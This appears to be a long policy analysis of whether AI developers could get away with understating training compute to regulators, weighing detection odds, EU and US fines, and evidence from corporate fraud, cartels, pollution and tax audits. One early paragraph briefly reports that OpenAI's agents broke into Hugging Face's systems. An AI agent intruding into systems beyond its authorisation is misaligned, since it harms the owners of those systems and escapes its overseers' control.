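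Access matters in other kinds of audit too. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much access they had. One task was to detect whether a developer had replaced a model's answer to a query with its answer to a different one. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive. The number of queries and the size of the auditing network mattered more when the task was to estimate whether a model treated two groups equally. The first task is closer to checking a compute report, because the developer supplies the evidence and may have falsified it. But for that task Goyal and colleagues used small models they had trained themselves, and they did not study compute figures.

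Outside investigators may get far less access than they need. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Auditors checking training compute on such terms might never see the chip records.

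### Power use and insiders

Electricity use is hard to hide, but it reveals more about a company's whole fleet of chips than about one training run. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, a fleet of that size could in principle perform 10^25 operations in about four hours, so its total power use can't show whether a particular model passed the threshold. Measuring power use at a single cluster would help more, although Heim and colleagues point out that it isn't proportional to the work done.

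Employees may know both the true total and the reason for the false one. If 20 people know about a false figure and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If five people know, it is about 10%. A developer can therefore lower the risk of detection by telling fewer people, though that is difficult when many engineers can read the training logs.

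The AI Office has an anonymous online reporting tool for people who work with providers of general-purpose models. Officials can use it to ask follow-up questions without learning the person's identity, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on another firm's model have a separate complaints channel, which is not anonymous. That channel covers Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, but the duty to notify the Commission is in Article 52, so a customer that suspects a hidden model would do better to complain about the missing safety measures than about the missing notice.

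### Why several channels add less than expected

If channels of detection are independent, the chance that at least one exposes a false report is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Suppose the chance of detecting a false compute figure is 10% through outside estimates, 20% through chip records, 5% through power use and 15% through insiders. If these channels are independent, the chance that at least one exposes the lie is 42%. It would be 20% if the other channels caught nothing that the chip records missed, and 50% if no two channels ever caught the same lie.

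The detection channels are unlikely to be independent, because a developer with its own data centre and a small, loyal team is hard to catch through any of them. Outside estimates also depend on people talking. The GPT-4 figure, for example, relies on secondhand reports.

Suppose half of all false reports are easy to expose, and four detection channels each catch 40% of those but none of the rest. Each channel then catches 20% of false reports overall. The formula for independent channels gives a 59% chance of detection, but the true figure is half of 1 − 0.6^4, or about 44%. Adding four more such channels would raise the formula's answer to 83% but the true figure only to 49%. An authority would gain more from adding a single channel that can catch reports in the other half.

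Shared errors weaken statistical tests in the same way. With one estimate that is typically off by a factor of two, the authority catches 26% of twofold understatements. Averaging two such estimates raises the detection rate to 41% if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 28% if both rely on the same guess about the number of chips, giving their errors a correlation of 0.8.

### The least-checked route

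Developers can choose how to lie, and a sensible one will choose the method that the authority checks least. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to treaties between states. To be sure nobody is breaking a rule on large-scale AI, an inspector has to check that declared computing was done as described, that it meets the rule, that known clusters did no undeclared work and that there are no hidden clusters. A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, so the chance of catching it is roughly that of the weakest check.

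For each way of falsifying a compute report, the authority should combine the chances that each channel would expose it, then find the way with the lowest combined chance of detection. The example below uses invented percentages and assumes the channels are independent to keep the arithmetic simple.

| How the developer lies | Outside estimate | Chip records | Insiders | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
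| Claims fewer training tokens | 25% | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| Labels part of the training as research | 10% | 5% | 15% | 27% |
| Trains partly on an undeclared cluster | 25% | 5% | 20% | 43% |

A developer that knows these chances will label training as research and face a 27% risk of detection. If the authority improves its chip records until they expose 80% of false token counts, the combined chance of detecting that lie rises to 87%, but the developer's risk stays at 27%. Encouraging insiders to report mislabelled training, so that their chance of exposing it rises from 15% to 40%, would raise the combined chance of detecting it to 49%. The undeclared cluster would then be the safest choice, with a 43% risk.

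Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may avoid the least-checked route if it is expensive. Suppose a false report gains €10 million and the fine is €80 million. Labelling training as research costs nothing and has a 10% risk of detection, so the developer gains €2 million on average. Renting chips through a shell company has only a 2% risk but costs €7 million, which reduces the average gain to €1.4 million. The developer would therefore label the training as research, despite the higher risk. An authority can deter some false reports by making them more expensive, even if it can't make them easy to detect.

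A developer might also split a large understatement between two methods so that each part is harder to see. Baker and colleagues note that this can raise or lower the risk of detection. If a developer splits a twofold understatement into two equal factors of 1.41, and each is checked by an independent test that is typically off by a factor of two, at least one test flags it 24% of the time. A single test of the whole understatement flags it 26% of the time.

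Baker and colleagues propose protecting every route with several layers. They describe six: security features on the chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that determined cheats could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Their study is a working paper without formal peer review, and it concerns states that would go to great lengths to hide a violation. A company has fewer ways than a state to silence witnesses, but an ordinary regulator has no intelligence service.

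### What time does to the odds

A false report that goes undetected in its first year can still be detected later. If the chance of detection is 10% each year, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Over ten years it is 65%. The EU's basic limitation period is five years, though investigators can restart it.

The formula assumes that the yearly chance of detection stays the same, which is probably too optimistic. Companies delete logs, replace chips and lose staff who remember the training run. If the chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of detection within five years is only 18%. A new owner, a lawsuit or a dismissed manager could instead raise the yearly chance.

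Some lies may also be much harder to detect than others. If half have a 20% chance of being detected each year and half have none, the average chance in the first year is again 10%, but the chance of detection within five years is 34% and can never exceed 50%, however long the period. The authority catches the easy cases early, so a growing share of those left are ones it can't detect.

Late detection also deters less. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, a 10% risk of detection each year for five years deters a developer about as much as a 32% chance of paying the same fine today.

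### What other hidden offences suggest

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much corporate fraud stays hidden, using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. After the scandal at its client Enron, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old frauds. Journalists were also looking, as were investors who bet on falling share prices.

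Dyck and colleagues compared frauds that had begun before the scandal in two groups, Andersen's former clients and other companies. If both groups had committed fraud equally often and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud in the first, the normal detection rate is

share of other companies with an exposed fraud / share of former Andersen clients with an exposed fraud

If investigators exposed fraud at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies, for example, the normal detection rate would be one third. The researchers' best estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It varied with the definition of fraud, from 29% for securities fraud that auditors exposed to 52% for cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission published an enforcement release. An earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), put the detection rate at one quarter.

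The estimate is probably too high, because the new auditors and other investigators probably missed some frauds. If they exposed only 80% of the frauds at Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would be 26% instead of 33%. The estimate would be too low if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies, because part of the gap between the groups would then reflect more fraud rather than better detection. Dyck and colleagues found no sign of this in eight measures of actual or likely fraud.

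Their detection rate also covers only part of p, which depends on proof and punishment as well as exposure. The companies settled the alleged securities frauds before a verdict, so nobody had proven intent in court. If a developer had the same one-third chance of exposure but an authority could prove and punish only half of the cases it found, p would be about 17%. The chance of exposure may be lower for compute, because training compute has no comparable group of professionals checking it, whereas large listed companies have outside auditors, analysts and lawyers looking for cases to bring.

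Researchers have estimated the chance of detecting a cartel, a group of companies that secretly agree on prices, from how long cartels lasted before authorities caught them. *Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) studied American cases from 1961 to 1988 and put the chance of detection at no more than 13% to 17% a year. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) found a yearly chance of 12.9% to 13.3% for cartels that the European Commission had convicted since 1969. A yearly chance of 13% to 17% gives a 50% to 61% chance of detection within five years.

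Both studies treat the start and end of cartels as random events with steady rates. If caught cartels lasted 6.25 years on average, cartels must end at a rate of about 16% a year. But some cartels collapse undetected. Caught cartels would have the same average duration if authorities exposed cartels at a rate of 16% a year and none collapsed, or if authorities exposed 4% a year and 12% collapsed. Authorities would eventually catch every cartel in the first case but only a quarter in the second. The durations of caught cartels can't be used to distinguish between these cases, which is why Bryant and Eckard's figure is a maximum.

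Cartels that are impossible to detect never enter the data, so Combe and colleagues describe their result as the chance of detection for cartels that authorities eventually detect. If half of all cartels were undetectable and the rest had a 13% yearly risk of detection, researchers would still estimate 13% from the caught cases, although the average risk across all cartels would initially be 6.5%.

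Merino Troncoso (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Estimation of Detection Probabilities*, examined whether caught cartels are a biased sample and concluded that they are not. He estimated a detection chance of about 15% from cartels discovered between 2011 and 2016. This is some reassurance, but similar results from the same kind of data can all be wrong for the same reason. Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, notes in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* that few papers have attempted such an estimate.

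Cartels may also be easier to expose than false compute reports. They need several companies to cooperate, any of which can betray the others, and their customers may notice unusual prices. A single company can file a false compute report without changing the product its customers receive.

Nobody can yet make a similar estimate for compute, because there are no known false reports to compare or time. Developers may be reporting honestly, or authorities may be failing to catch the ones that lie. If developers had filed ten false reports, each with a 10% chance of coming to light, there would still be a 35% chance that none had come to light.

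## Are today's penalties large enough?

A fine can deter a false report only if the developer's gain is no larger than p × F, the chance of punishment multiplied by the fine. Suppose two hypothetical developers sell general-purpose models in the EU, one with an annual turnover of €200 million and the other with €50 billion. The EU could fine the smaller one up to €15 million and the larger one up to €1.5 billion. The table shows the largest gain that each maximum penalty can deter, with the American state penalties for comparison. The figures are illustrative, and they are generous because they assume that the authority always imposes the maximum.

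| Maximum penalty | 10% chance of punishment | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, smaller developer: €15 million | €1.5 million | €4.5 million | €9 million |
| EU, larger developer: €1.5 billion | €150 million | €450 million | €900 million |
| State penalty for a first violation: $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| New York or Illinois, later violation: $3 million | $300,000 | $900,000 | $1.8 million |
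| New York or Illinois, a year at $1,000 a day: $365,000 | $36,500 | $109,500 | $219,000 |

The three chances of punishment roughly cover the range of the earlier examples and the estimates for fraud and cartels, though 60% is optimistic for a false compute figure. Only the larger developer could owe the state penalties, because the smaller one has less than $500 million in revenue. At a 30% chance of punishment, a $3 million penalty deters a false report only if the developer would gain less than $900,000 from it, an amount the larger developer earns in about eight minutes.

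### The EU ceiling in days of revenue

For any developer with a turnover above €500 million, the EU ceiling of 3% equals about 11 days of revenue (0.03 × 365). It deters a gain worth about 1.1 days of revenue if the chance of punishment is 10%, 3.3 days at 30%, and 6.6 days at 60%. The fixed €15 million is a heavier burden on the smaller developer, at 27 days of revenue, so a 30% chance of punishment deters a gain worth about eight days.

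Comparing the penalty ceiling with a month's revenue makes the ceiling look too low. A developer that skips safety evaluations might release a model a month early, but a month's delay would cost it much less than a month's revenue. During the delay, it keeps selling its older models and saves the cost of running the new one, and a delay caused by EU rules need not affect sales elsewhere.

Suppose the larger developer makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, the new model would raise those sales by 10%, and half of the extra revenue is profit. Its total revenue is €137 million a day, so each day of delay costs it

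€137 million × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ €1.4 million

A 30-day delay costs about €41 million, or 1% of the €4.1 billion the company takes in over the same period. The loss would be larger if customers signed long contracts with a rival in the meantime, and about five times as large if the company held the model back worldwide.

The smaller developer depends more on each model. A 30-day delay costs it about €3.3 million if it makes 80% of its sales in the EU, the new model would raise those sales by half, and half of the extra revenue is again profit.

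### What compliance costs

A developer that gains no time from a false report still saves the cost of complying with the duties. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated this cost from a draft of the Act that was stricter than the other proposals then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and that each tenfold increase in compute would lengthen the work by a third. Including outside evaluators, documentation and quality management, the total came to about €1 million for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26.

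The Future Society is an advocacy group that was arguing for stricter rules, so it had a reason to find low compliance costs. Its estimate used high San Francisco salaries, but also assumed that every affected company already had a team testing its models for dangerous behaviour. A newcomer just above the threshold may have to build that team from nothing. The Future Society put the cost of compliance at about €1 million, or 0.42% of the investment in a 10^25 model. That percentage assumes the developer buys all its chips, which brings the investment to €234 million. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. If the run cost €50 million, compliance would add 2%.

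American estimates are lower because most of the duties are paperwork. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S* reports that the Commerce Department expected its abandoned reporting rule to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. At about $100 an hour, the rate that a Californian impact assessment used for lawyers, that is roughly $33,000 per company. Industry groups called the estimate far too low. The head of Pundi X, a cryptocurrency payments company, guessed $570,000 to $815,500 a year, although such a company has little experience of training frontier models.

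For New York's law, AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* asked several language models how many hours compliance would take. Their estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At the same hourly rate, the first year would cost about $110,000 to $280,000. Language models' guesses are weak evidence, but even the highest of these costs is below $300,000, the expected loss from a $1 million penalty with a 30% chance of punishment.

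CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones, which mirror existing industry practice. A developer that already publishes a safety framework saves little by escaping a duty to publish one. The state penalties may therefore be enough to deter a developer that only wants to avoid paperwork, but not one that expects to gain millions by releasing a model sooner.

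### Comparing the fine with the gain

The next table shows the compliance costs at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP plus the invented costs of a 30-day delay. The last row is based on the assumption that the Commission sets fines at 5% to 22% of the maximum, as it did in the merger cases over false information.

| | Smaller developer | Larger developer |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost saved | €1 million | €1.4 million |
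| Profit from releasing 30 days earlier | €3.3 million | €41 million |
| Fine needed at a 10% chance of punishment | €43 million | €425 million |
| Fine needed at 30% | €14 million | €142 million |
| Fine needed at 60% | €7 million | €71 million |
| Legal ceiling | €15 million | €1.5 billion |
| Likely fine, judging by the merger cases | €0.75–3.3 million | €75–330 million |

The Commission can legally fine the larger developer enough to deter false reports at all three chances of punishment. If the delay were worldwide, however, deterrence at a 10% chance would require a fine of about €2.1 billion, which is above the legal ceiling. For the smaller developer, the €15 million ceiling is too low at a 10% chance and barely high enough at 30%. If compliance cost that developer €3 million instead of €1 million, the ceiling would be too low at 30% as well.

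Likely fines matter more than the maximum, and they look too small to deter the smaller developer even at a 60% chance of punishment. The merger cases are an imperfect guide, since they involved large companies and a maximum of 1% of turnover. But a recent fine on Google was an even smaller share of the maximum. In July 2026 the Commission fined the company €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large online platforms. The law allows fines of up to 10% of turnover, and an EU official said this one was 0.22% of Google's annual revenue, according to The AZB's *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google antitrust fine sparks fresh trade row*. That is about 2% of the maximum. At the same rate, the larger developer would pay €33 million for a false compute figure, which would not deter it from seeking a €42 million gain even if punishment were certain.

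### Who could get away with it

The developers that would gain the most euros from a false report are often the least likely to get away with one. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have to understate its compute by a factor of 50 to get below the EU threshold, and even a rough outside estimate would expose that. Outside estimates rarely expose a false report from a developer just above the threshold, so the 10% column is realistic for that developer unless there are chip records or an insider. If the developer is also a small company, it faces the lowest maximum fine in euros and the lowest chance of punishment.

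A large company can also be near a threshold. *SB 53 FAQs*, which describes an earlier version of the California bill, stated that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the bill's compute threshold, and that a training run of that size would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. Many companies can afford that, including some that earn most of their revenue from products other than AI. If such a company trained its first large model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and didn't disclose it, the public record would not show that the company had passed the threshold.

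A developer near the EU threshold can openly argue for an exemption instead of lying, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* notes. Suppose the smaller developer has a 30% chance of winning that argument, and winning would save it the full €4.3 million. Arguing openly is then worth €1.3 million on average, so lying adds only €3 million, and a 30% chance of a €10 million fine is enough to deter it. The option of seeking an exemption does least to deter lying about dangerous models, because their developers have little chance of getting one.

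### Losses beyond the fine

A proven lie can cost a developer profits as well as a fine. If the Commission took the larger developer's models off the EU market for two months, the company would lose about €830 million in profit at a 50% margin. If the Commission did this in one proven case out of ten, the average sanction would rise by €83 million, more than the lowest likely fine in the table. For the smaller developer, the average would rise by only €1.3 million.

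Customers may also leave. If the smaller developer lost a tenth of its sales for a year, it would lose about €10 million in profit. With a €15 million fine, the total loss would be about €25 million. That would deter a false report worth up to €7.5 million to the developer if the chance of punishment were 30%, but only up to €2.5 million if it were 10%.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, measured such losses for companies caught falsifying their accounts. They examined all 585 companies that American federal authorities had targeted for financial misrepresentation from 1978 to 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The companies lost 38% of their market value on average when news of the misconduct came out, and the researchers divided this loss into three parts:

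- 24.5% was the correction of a share price that the false accounts had inflated.
- 8.8% was expected legal penalties, including the cost of settling shareholder lawsuits.
- 66.6% was what remained, which they attributed to lost reputation.

The reputational loss was therefore more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. Karpoff told the University of Washington that the largest losses arose because dishonest companies lose customers and pay more to borrow. The researchers calculated the reputational loss as what remained after subtracting the first two parts, so it would also include any error in those parts and the effect of any other bad news that reached investors at the same time.

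If a false compute figure damaged a developer's reputation as much, modest fines would be enough in many cases. A €3 million fine on the smaller developer would bring a reputational loss of €22.5 million. At a 30% chance of punishment, the two together would deter false reports that gain the developer up to about €7.7 million, well above the €4.3 million in the example.

Customers would probably react less strongly to a false compute figure, because it deceives a regulator and leaves the product unchanged. False financial accounts, by contrast, deceive the investors and lenders who set a company's share price and borrowing costs. Pollution is a closer comparison, because it mostly harms outsiders rather than customers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found in 2005 that companies caught breaking environmental rules lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, with little sign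 of a further loss from damaged reputation.

Some customers do have reason to care. Karpoff and colleagues found larger reputational losses at companies that rely more on implicit contracts, meaning promises that customers and suppliers trust but can't easily enforce in court. A bank that builds services on a developer's model relies on such promises when it assumes the developer will keep the model safe and available. It might switch suppliers if it learned that the developer had skipped safety evaluations, or if it feared that the Commission would withdraw the model. It would have much less reason to switch if the model was only 10% over the threshold and the developer had tested it properly.

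### The case against larger fines

The penalties that look too low are also hard to raise fairly. If the chance of punishment were 10%, deterring the smaller developer would take a €43 million fine, more than a fifth of its annual turnover, for a lie that gained it €4.3 million. A court might well find that disproportionate, and the fine could bankrupt the company. The larger developer's maximum fine of €1.5 billion is already about 35 times the gain in the example and more than 1,000 times the compliance cost, so a higher ceiling would be hard to justify unless the chance of punishment were extremely low.

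Larger fines also worry honest developers when the counting rules are unclear. Suppose the smaller developer calculates that it used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but sees a 3% chance that the Commission will count some of its research runs as training and find it negligent. With a €15 million fine, that risk costs it €450,000 on average, less than the €1 million it would pay to comply with duties it doesn't believe it has. With a €43 million fine, the risk costs €1.3 million, so it would do better to notify the Commission or train a smaller model. A few unnecessary notices do little harm, but many would take up the AI Office's time, and smaller models may be less useful. Clearer rules on what counts as research would reduce this risk without weakening the penalty for deliberate lies.

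The EU also risks political retaliation when it fines American companies. The day after the Commission fined Google in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened new tariffs. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reported that he said his administration was launching an investigation into the EU's trade practices. He intended to use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States impose tariffs over trade practices it considers unfair.

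Four months later, the Townhall opinion piece *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging the president to start that investigation, so it had apparently not formally begun. The piece also attacked France's Europe minister for describing the roughly $5 billion from another Google fine as "a new revenue stream". Very large fines make it easier for critics to claim that the EU punishes American companies for the money.

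On 25 November, the United States proposed tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods, or 20% if consultations fail. The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) explains that these tariffs are based on a finding of excess manufacturing capacity, not on the treatment of technology companies. They should therefore not be counted as a consequence of the Google fine.

In September the US Justice Department also applied to support the social media company X in its court case against a €120 million EU fine, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The department warned that upholding the fine could have significant implications for other American companies that provide digital services in the EU. A European Commission spokesperson replied that the EU was enforcing its laws objectively and had plenty of evidence.

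A trade dispute could cost far more than any fine under the AI Act would raise. The EU sells roughly €500 billion of goods to the United States each year, so a tariff increase of one percentage point would add about €5 billion in duties, though American buyers would pay part of that. This is more than three times the maximum fine on the larger developer.

Political pressure may already affect enforcement. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale* cites a September Financial Times report that tariff threats have influenced how the European Commission handles cases against American companies over the past 18 months. One European official told the newspaper that the EU avoids unnecessary provocations over technology. Anthony Whelan, the EU's most senior competition official, denied that geopolitical pressure stops the Commission from opening investigations.

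If the Commission did hesitate, it would lower the chance of punishment for the developers that face the highest fines. Suppose it dropped half of the cases it could prove against American companies. The larger developer's chance of punishment would fall from 30% to 15%, and the €1.5 billion ceiling would deter a gain of only €225 million instead of €450 million. Doubling the ceiling would restore the €450 million if the chance of punishment stayed at 15%, but it would also give the US government more reason to object and the Commission more reason to hesitate.

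## Does a higher chance of detection deter more than a higher fine?

If a developer cares only about how much money it ends up with on average, doubling the chance of punishment deters a false compute report as well as doubling the fine, because both double the expected fine, p × F. An authority could then choose whichever is cheaper. Most developers differ from this one in some way, and some of these differences make a higher chance of punishment deter more, while others favor a higher fine.

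### What breaks the tie

Suppose the fine is €40 million and the chance of punishment is 10%. The table shows the average loss that four kinds of developer would expect from a false report.

| Developer | At the start | Double the chance | Double the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the fine in full and loses nothing else | €4 million | €8 million | €8 million |
| Has only €40 million to lose | €4 million | €8 million | €4 million |
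| Also loses €40 million in profit when customers learn of the lie | €8 million | €16 million | €12 million |
| Reads the law but doesn't notice that checks have become more common | €4 million | €4 million | €8 million |

The third row probably describes many large companies. They lose customers if they are exposed, whatever the size of the fine, so a higher chance of exposure raises their expected losses from both the fine and the lost customers, while a higher fine raises only the first.

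Doubling the fine deters a risk-averse developer more than doubling the chance of detection does. The developer in the earlier example is worth €100 million, and losing half its wealth is as bad for it as doubling it is good. If lying gains it €10 million, it will lie when it faces a 10% chance of a €40 million fine. It will still lie, by a narrow margin, if the chance doubles to 20%, but not if the chance stays at 10% and the fine doubles to €80 million. Becker inferred that offenders who respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size must enjoy risk. The second and third rows of the table show how a developer that does not enjoy risk could respond in the same way.

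Any fine deters less when it is delayed, because developers discount future losses, and checking more often only partly makes up for this. Over five years, doubling the yearly chance of punishment from 10% to 20% increases the deterrent effect by only about two thirds, because the authority can punish the same lie only once. Doubling the fine would double the effect.

Developers can look up the maximum fine but have to guess the chance of punishment, so deterrence depends on what they believe that chance to be. Suppose lying gains a developer €10 million, the fine is €50 million and the true chance of punishment is 20%, which is just enough to deter it. If the developer believes the chance is 5%, it expects to lose only €2.5 million and lies. Doubling the fine wouldn't deter it, and neither would doubling the true chance if it didn't notice, but convincing it of the true chance would. Correcting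 a developer that overestimates the risk would weaken deterrence, so an authority that rarely checks has a reason not to publicise its audit rate.

*Arrested Development*, a criminology article, reports that several studies have tested whether individuals' beliefs about punishment match the actual risk, and that none found any evidence that they do. A developer with a legal department probably follows enforcement more closely than most people do. But the EU's AI Office has never fined anyone over a compute figure, so even good lawyers have little evidence for estimating the risk.

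### Crime by individuals

Much of the evidence that certainty deters more than severity comes from ordinary crime. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, reviewed this research and found that making already long prison sentences longer has at most a modest deterrent effect. In a later chapter with the same title, Nagin describes some of the studies behind this view:

- In California, a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. Police arrested people who already had two such convictions about 20% less often than similar people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one.
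- In Florida, penalties rise sharply when offenders turn 18, but researchers found no clear drop in offending at that age.
- In a randomised trial with people who owed court-ordered fines, the imminent threat of jail was a powerful incentive to pay, even when the jail term was short.

Nagin concludes that the chance of apprehension deters more than the severity of the punishment, though apprehension must still have unpleasant consequences. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of his work by the US National Institute of Justice, is less cautious and calls the certainty of apprehension "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

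One of Nagin's explanations, which resembles the third row of the table, is that people who are arrested can lose their standing with family, friends and employers, even if the sentence is light. Similarly, a company could lose customers over a false compute figure, even if the fine is small.

The evidence on severity is harder to apply to companies. Higher fines may affect developers more than longer sentences affect young offenders, because a developer's lawyers will have read the clause on fines, while a teenager may not know the sentence for car theft. The evidence applies better to managers who could go to prison. Raising their maximum sentence from five years to twenty would probably deter them less than making prosecution more likely.

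### How paper mills reacted to their neighbours' fines

Pollution reporting is a closer parallel to compute reporting, because the offenders are companies that report on themselves. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills that had to report their water pollution every month. From 1988 to 1996, regulators inspected each mill about 1.1 times a year. The data contain 423 violations but only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

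After a fine, the chance of a violation across all the mills in the same state was about 64% lower in the first year and about 27% lower in the second. Most of the reduction came from mills that had not paid a fine. Adding the fined mill's own extra response raised the first-year reduction only to 67%, and that extra response was not statistically significant.

A typical fine was small for a large mill, so it probably worked by making other mills think a fine was more likely. Suppose a developer puts its chance of being fined at 10%, based on the equivalent of ten past cases, one of which ended in a fine. If the authority then fines a rival, the developer has seen two fines in eleven cases and raises its estimate to 18%. A first fine for a false compute figure might also have a large effect, because developers have so few cases to learn from.

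Shimshack and Ward also estimated that a 1% larger fine reduced violations by only 0.11%. At that rate, doubling a fine would reduce them by about 7%, far less than the effect of imposing one at all. This is weaker evidence for certainty over severity than it seems. The calculation uses the logarithm of the fines, so it produces a single estimate for both the step from no fine to some fine and the difference between a small fine and a large one. With only 24 fines, the step from none to some largely determines that estimate.

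At the mills, an additional inspection reduced violations much less than an additional fine did, and formal warnings had no detectable effect. This doesn't mean that detection was unimportant, because regulators usually knew about violations already from the mills' own reports. The mills didn't know whether the regulator would act on them. Detection is a weak point for compute figures, so an extra check could deter more than an extra inspection did at the mills.

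The study is also limited because it measured pollution rather than lying. A mill that sees its neighbour fined could pollute less, or it could under-report its pollution. Shimshack and Ward checked for under-reporting by comparing reports from months with and without an inspection, and found no significant difference, even after recent fines. But inspectors had to discuss their plans with a mill's managers beforehand, so the mill might have cut its pollution for the visit. Mills also had a strong separate reason to report honestly, because employees who falsified the figures could go to prison. Similarly, a developer that sees a rival fined for skipping safety evaluations might start doing its own, or it might hide its compute more carefully.

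The effect also faded quickly. If the AI Office fined one developer every three years and the others reacted as the mills did, false reports would fall by 64% in the first year, 27% in the second and perhaps not at all in the third, an average of about 30%. A developer that trains one major model a year could wait until the effect had faded before filing a false report.

Companies also differ in how they respond to enforcement. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why do Plants Comply*, studied air pollution at 116 mills from 1979 to 1990 and found that enforcement increased compliance, but that pulp mills responded less to inspections than other mills did. A regulator with only a few dozen AI developers has to consider how particular companies will react, because it can't plan for the average response as a regulator with hundreds of mills can.

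### Fines that rise for repeat offenders

An authority can also concentrate checks and fines on companies that have already broken the rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency does this under the Clean Air Act by giving some plants with serious or repeated violations "high priority" status. One Texas oil refinery entered this status in 2011 after a leak. When it had a minor release in 2012, the regulator fined it twice as much as it had for similar releases before. The refinery returned to normal scrutiny in 2013, after investing twice in controlling and monitoring its pollution.

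Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effects of this policy using data on 107,705 industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. Ordinary violators invested in pollution control in 4.9% of quarters and high-priority violators in 17.5%. High-priority plants may have had bigger problems to fix, so the researchers also built a model of what inspections, fines and investments cost each plant, and used it to simulate a regulator that ignored a plant's history.

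Without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164% if fines stayed at the same level. Keeping damage constant would require raising fines by 519%, to about six times as much. These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on its model of how plants make decisions being right. They also don't separate the effect of a higher chance of detection from that of higher fines, because high-priority plants face both more inspections and higher fines.

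The result is still useful for compute reporting, because escalation spares most companies from heavy fines. Suppose lying gains a developer €10 million, the chance of punishment is 20% and the fine is €30 million. The average loss is only €6 million, so the developer lies. Suppose the authority also examines the records of every model that a convicted developer trains over the next few years, which costs the developer €20 million in staff time and delays. The total loss from being punished rises to €50 million and the average loss to €10 million, just enough to cancel the gain from lying. Honest developers pay nothing extra unless they suffer a false alarm.

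Escalating fines require repeated offences, though, and developers file rarely, whereas Blundell and colleagues recorded each plant's status every quarter. A developer that files one false figure a year and has a 20% chance of being punished each time would wait five years, on average, for its first penalty. The increase from $1 million to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois would therefore seldom matter, and a developer that plans only one big lie can ignore it.

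### What Danish taxpayers hid

A Danish experiment varied the chance of detection without changing the penalties. *Unwilling or unable to cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups a letter warning them of an audit. Some letters gave the chance as 50%, others as 100%.

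The audits found almost no evasion of tax on income that employers, banks or other third parties also reported to the tax authority. For income that only the taxpayer reported, people had evaded tax on roughly 40%. Earlier audits and warning letters led people to declare more of this self-reported income, but had no effect on income that third parties reported, where there was little evasion to reduce. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) concludes that advanced economies have little tax evasion mainly because third-party reports make cheating difficult, rather than because taxpayers are reluctant to cheat.

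The experiment shows that people respond to a higher perceived chance of an audit. It can't show that they would have responded less to a higher fine, because the researchers didn't vary the fine. They also didn't randomly assign which income third parties reported. Self-employed people have more self-reported income and may differ from employees in other ways. But the gap between almost nothing and 40% is so large that differences in character are unlikely to explain all of it.

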